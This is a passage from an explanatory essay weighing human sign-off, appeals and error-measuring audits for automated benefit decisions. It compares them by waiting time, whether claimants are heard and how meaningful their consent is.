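Under sign-off, all 10,000 people wait, including those whose decisions were never in doubt. If each check adds a day, they wait 10,000 days in total. In return, the reviewer can correct a mistake before it does harm. The reviewer normally works from the file, so applicants are heard only if the reviewer contacts them. Applicants could agree to the procedure if the organisation described it beforehand, but agreement would mean little from someone who needs the money and has nowhere else to apply.

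Under appeals, fewer people wait, but each waits longer. If each appeal takes 30 days, the 390 people who appeal wait a total of 11,700 days, slightly more than the total for everyone under sign-off. About 200 of them are waiting for a result they should have had at the start. An agency can reduce the harm by continuing to pay an existing benefit until the appeal is over.

The 390 people who appealed are heard if they can add evidence and the reviewer reads it, but the 300 who received wrong decisions and did not appeal are not heard. Appealing is also not the same as consenting, since someone may use the only procedure available while objecting to its deadline or its reviewer. Consent would be more meaningful if people could choose at the start between an automated decision with an appeal and a decision by a person, without a penalty for choosing the person.

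An audit that only measures errors makes nobody wait, and claimants are heard only if the auditors contact them. Individuals have less to consent to, beyond letting another person read their file. Claimants' groups could agree on larger questions, such as who does the audit and whether the results are public, much as Korea's players are discussing the strike zone. An audit that could reverse decisions would need much stronger consent, because some of the 47 people whose correct decisions it would overturn might lose money they were entitled to, months after they thought the matter was settled and without having asked for a review.
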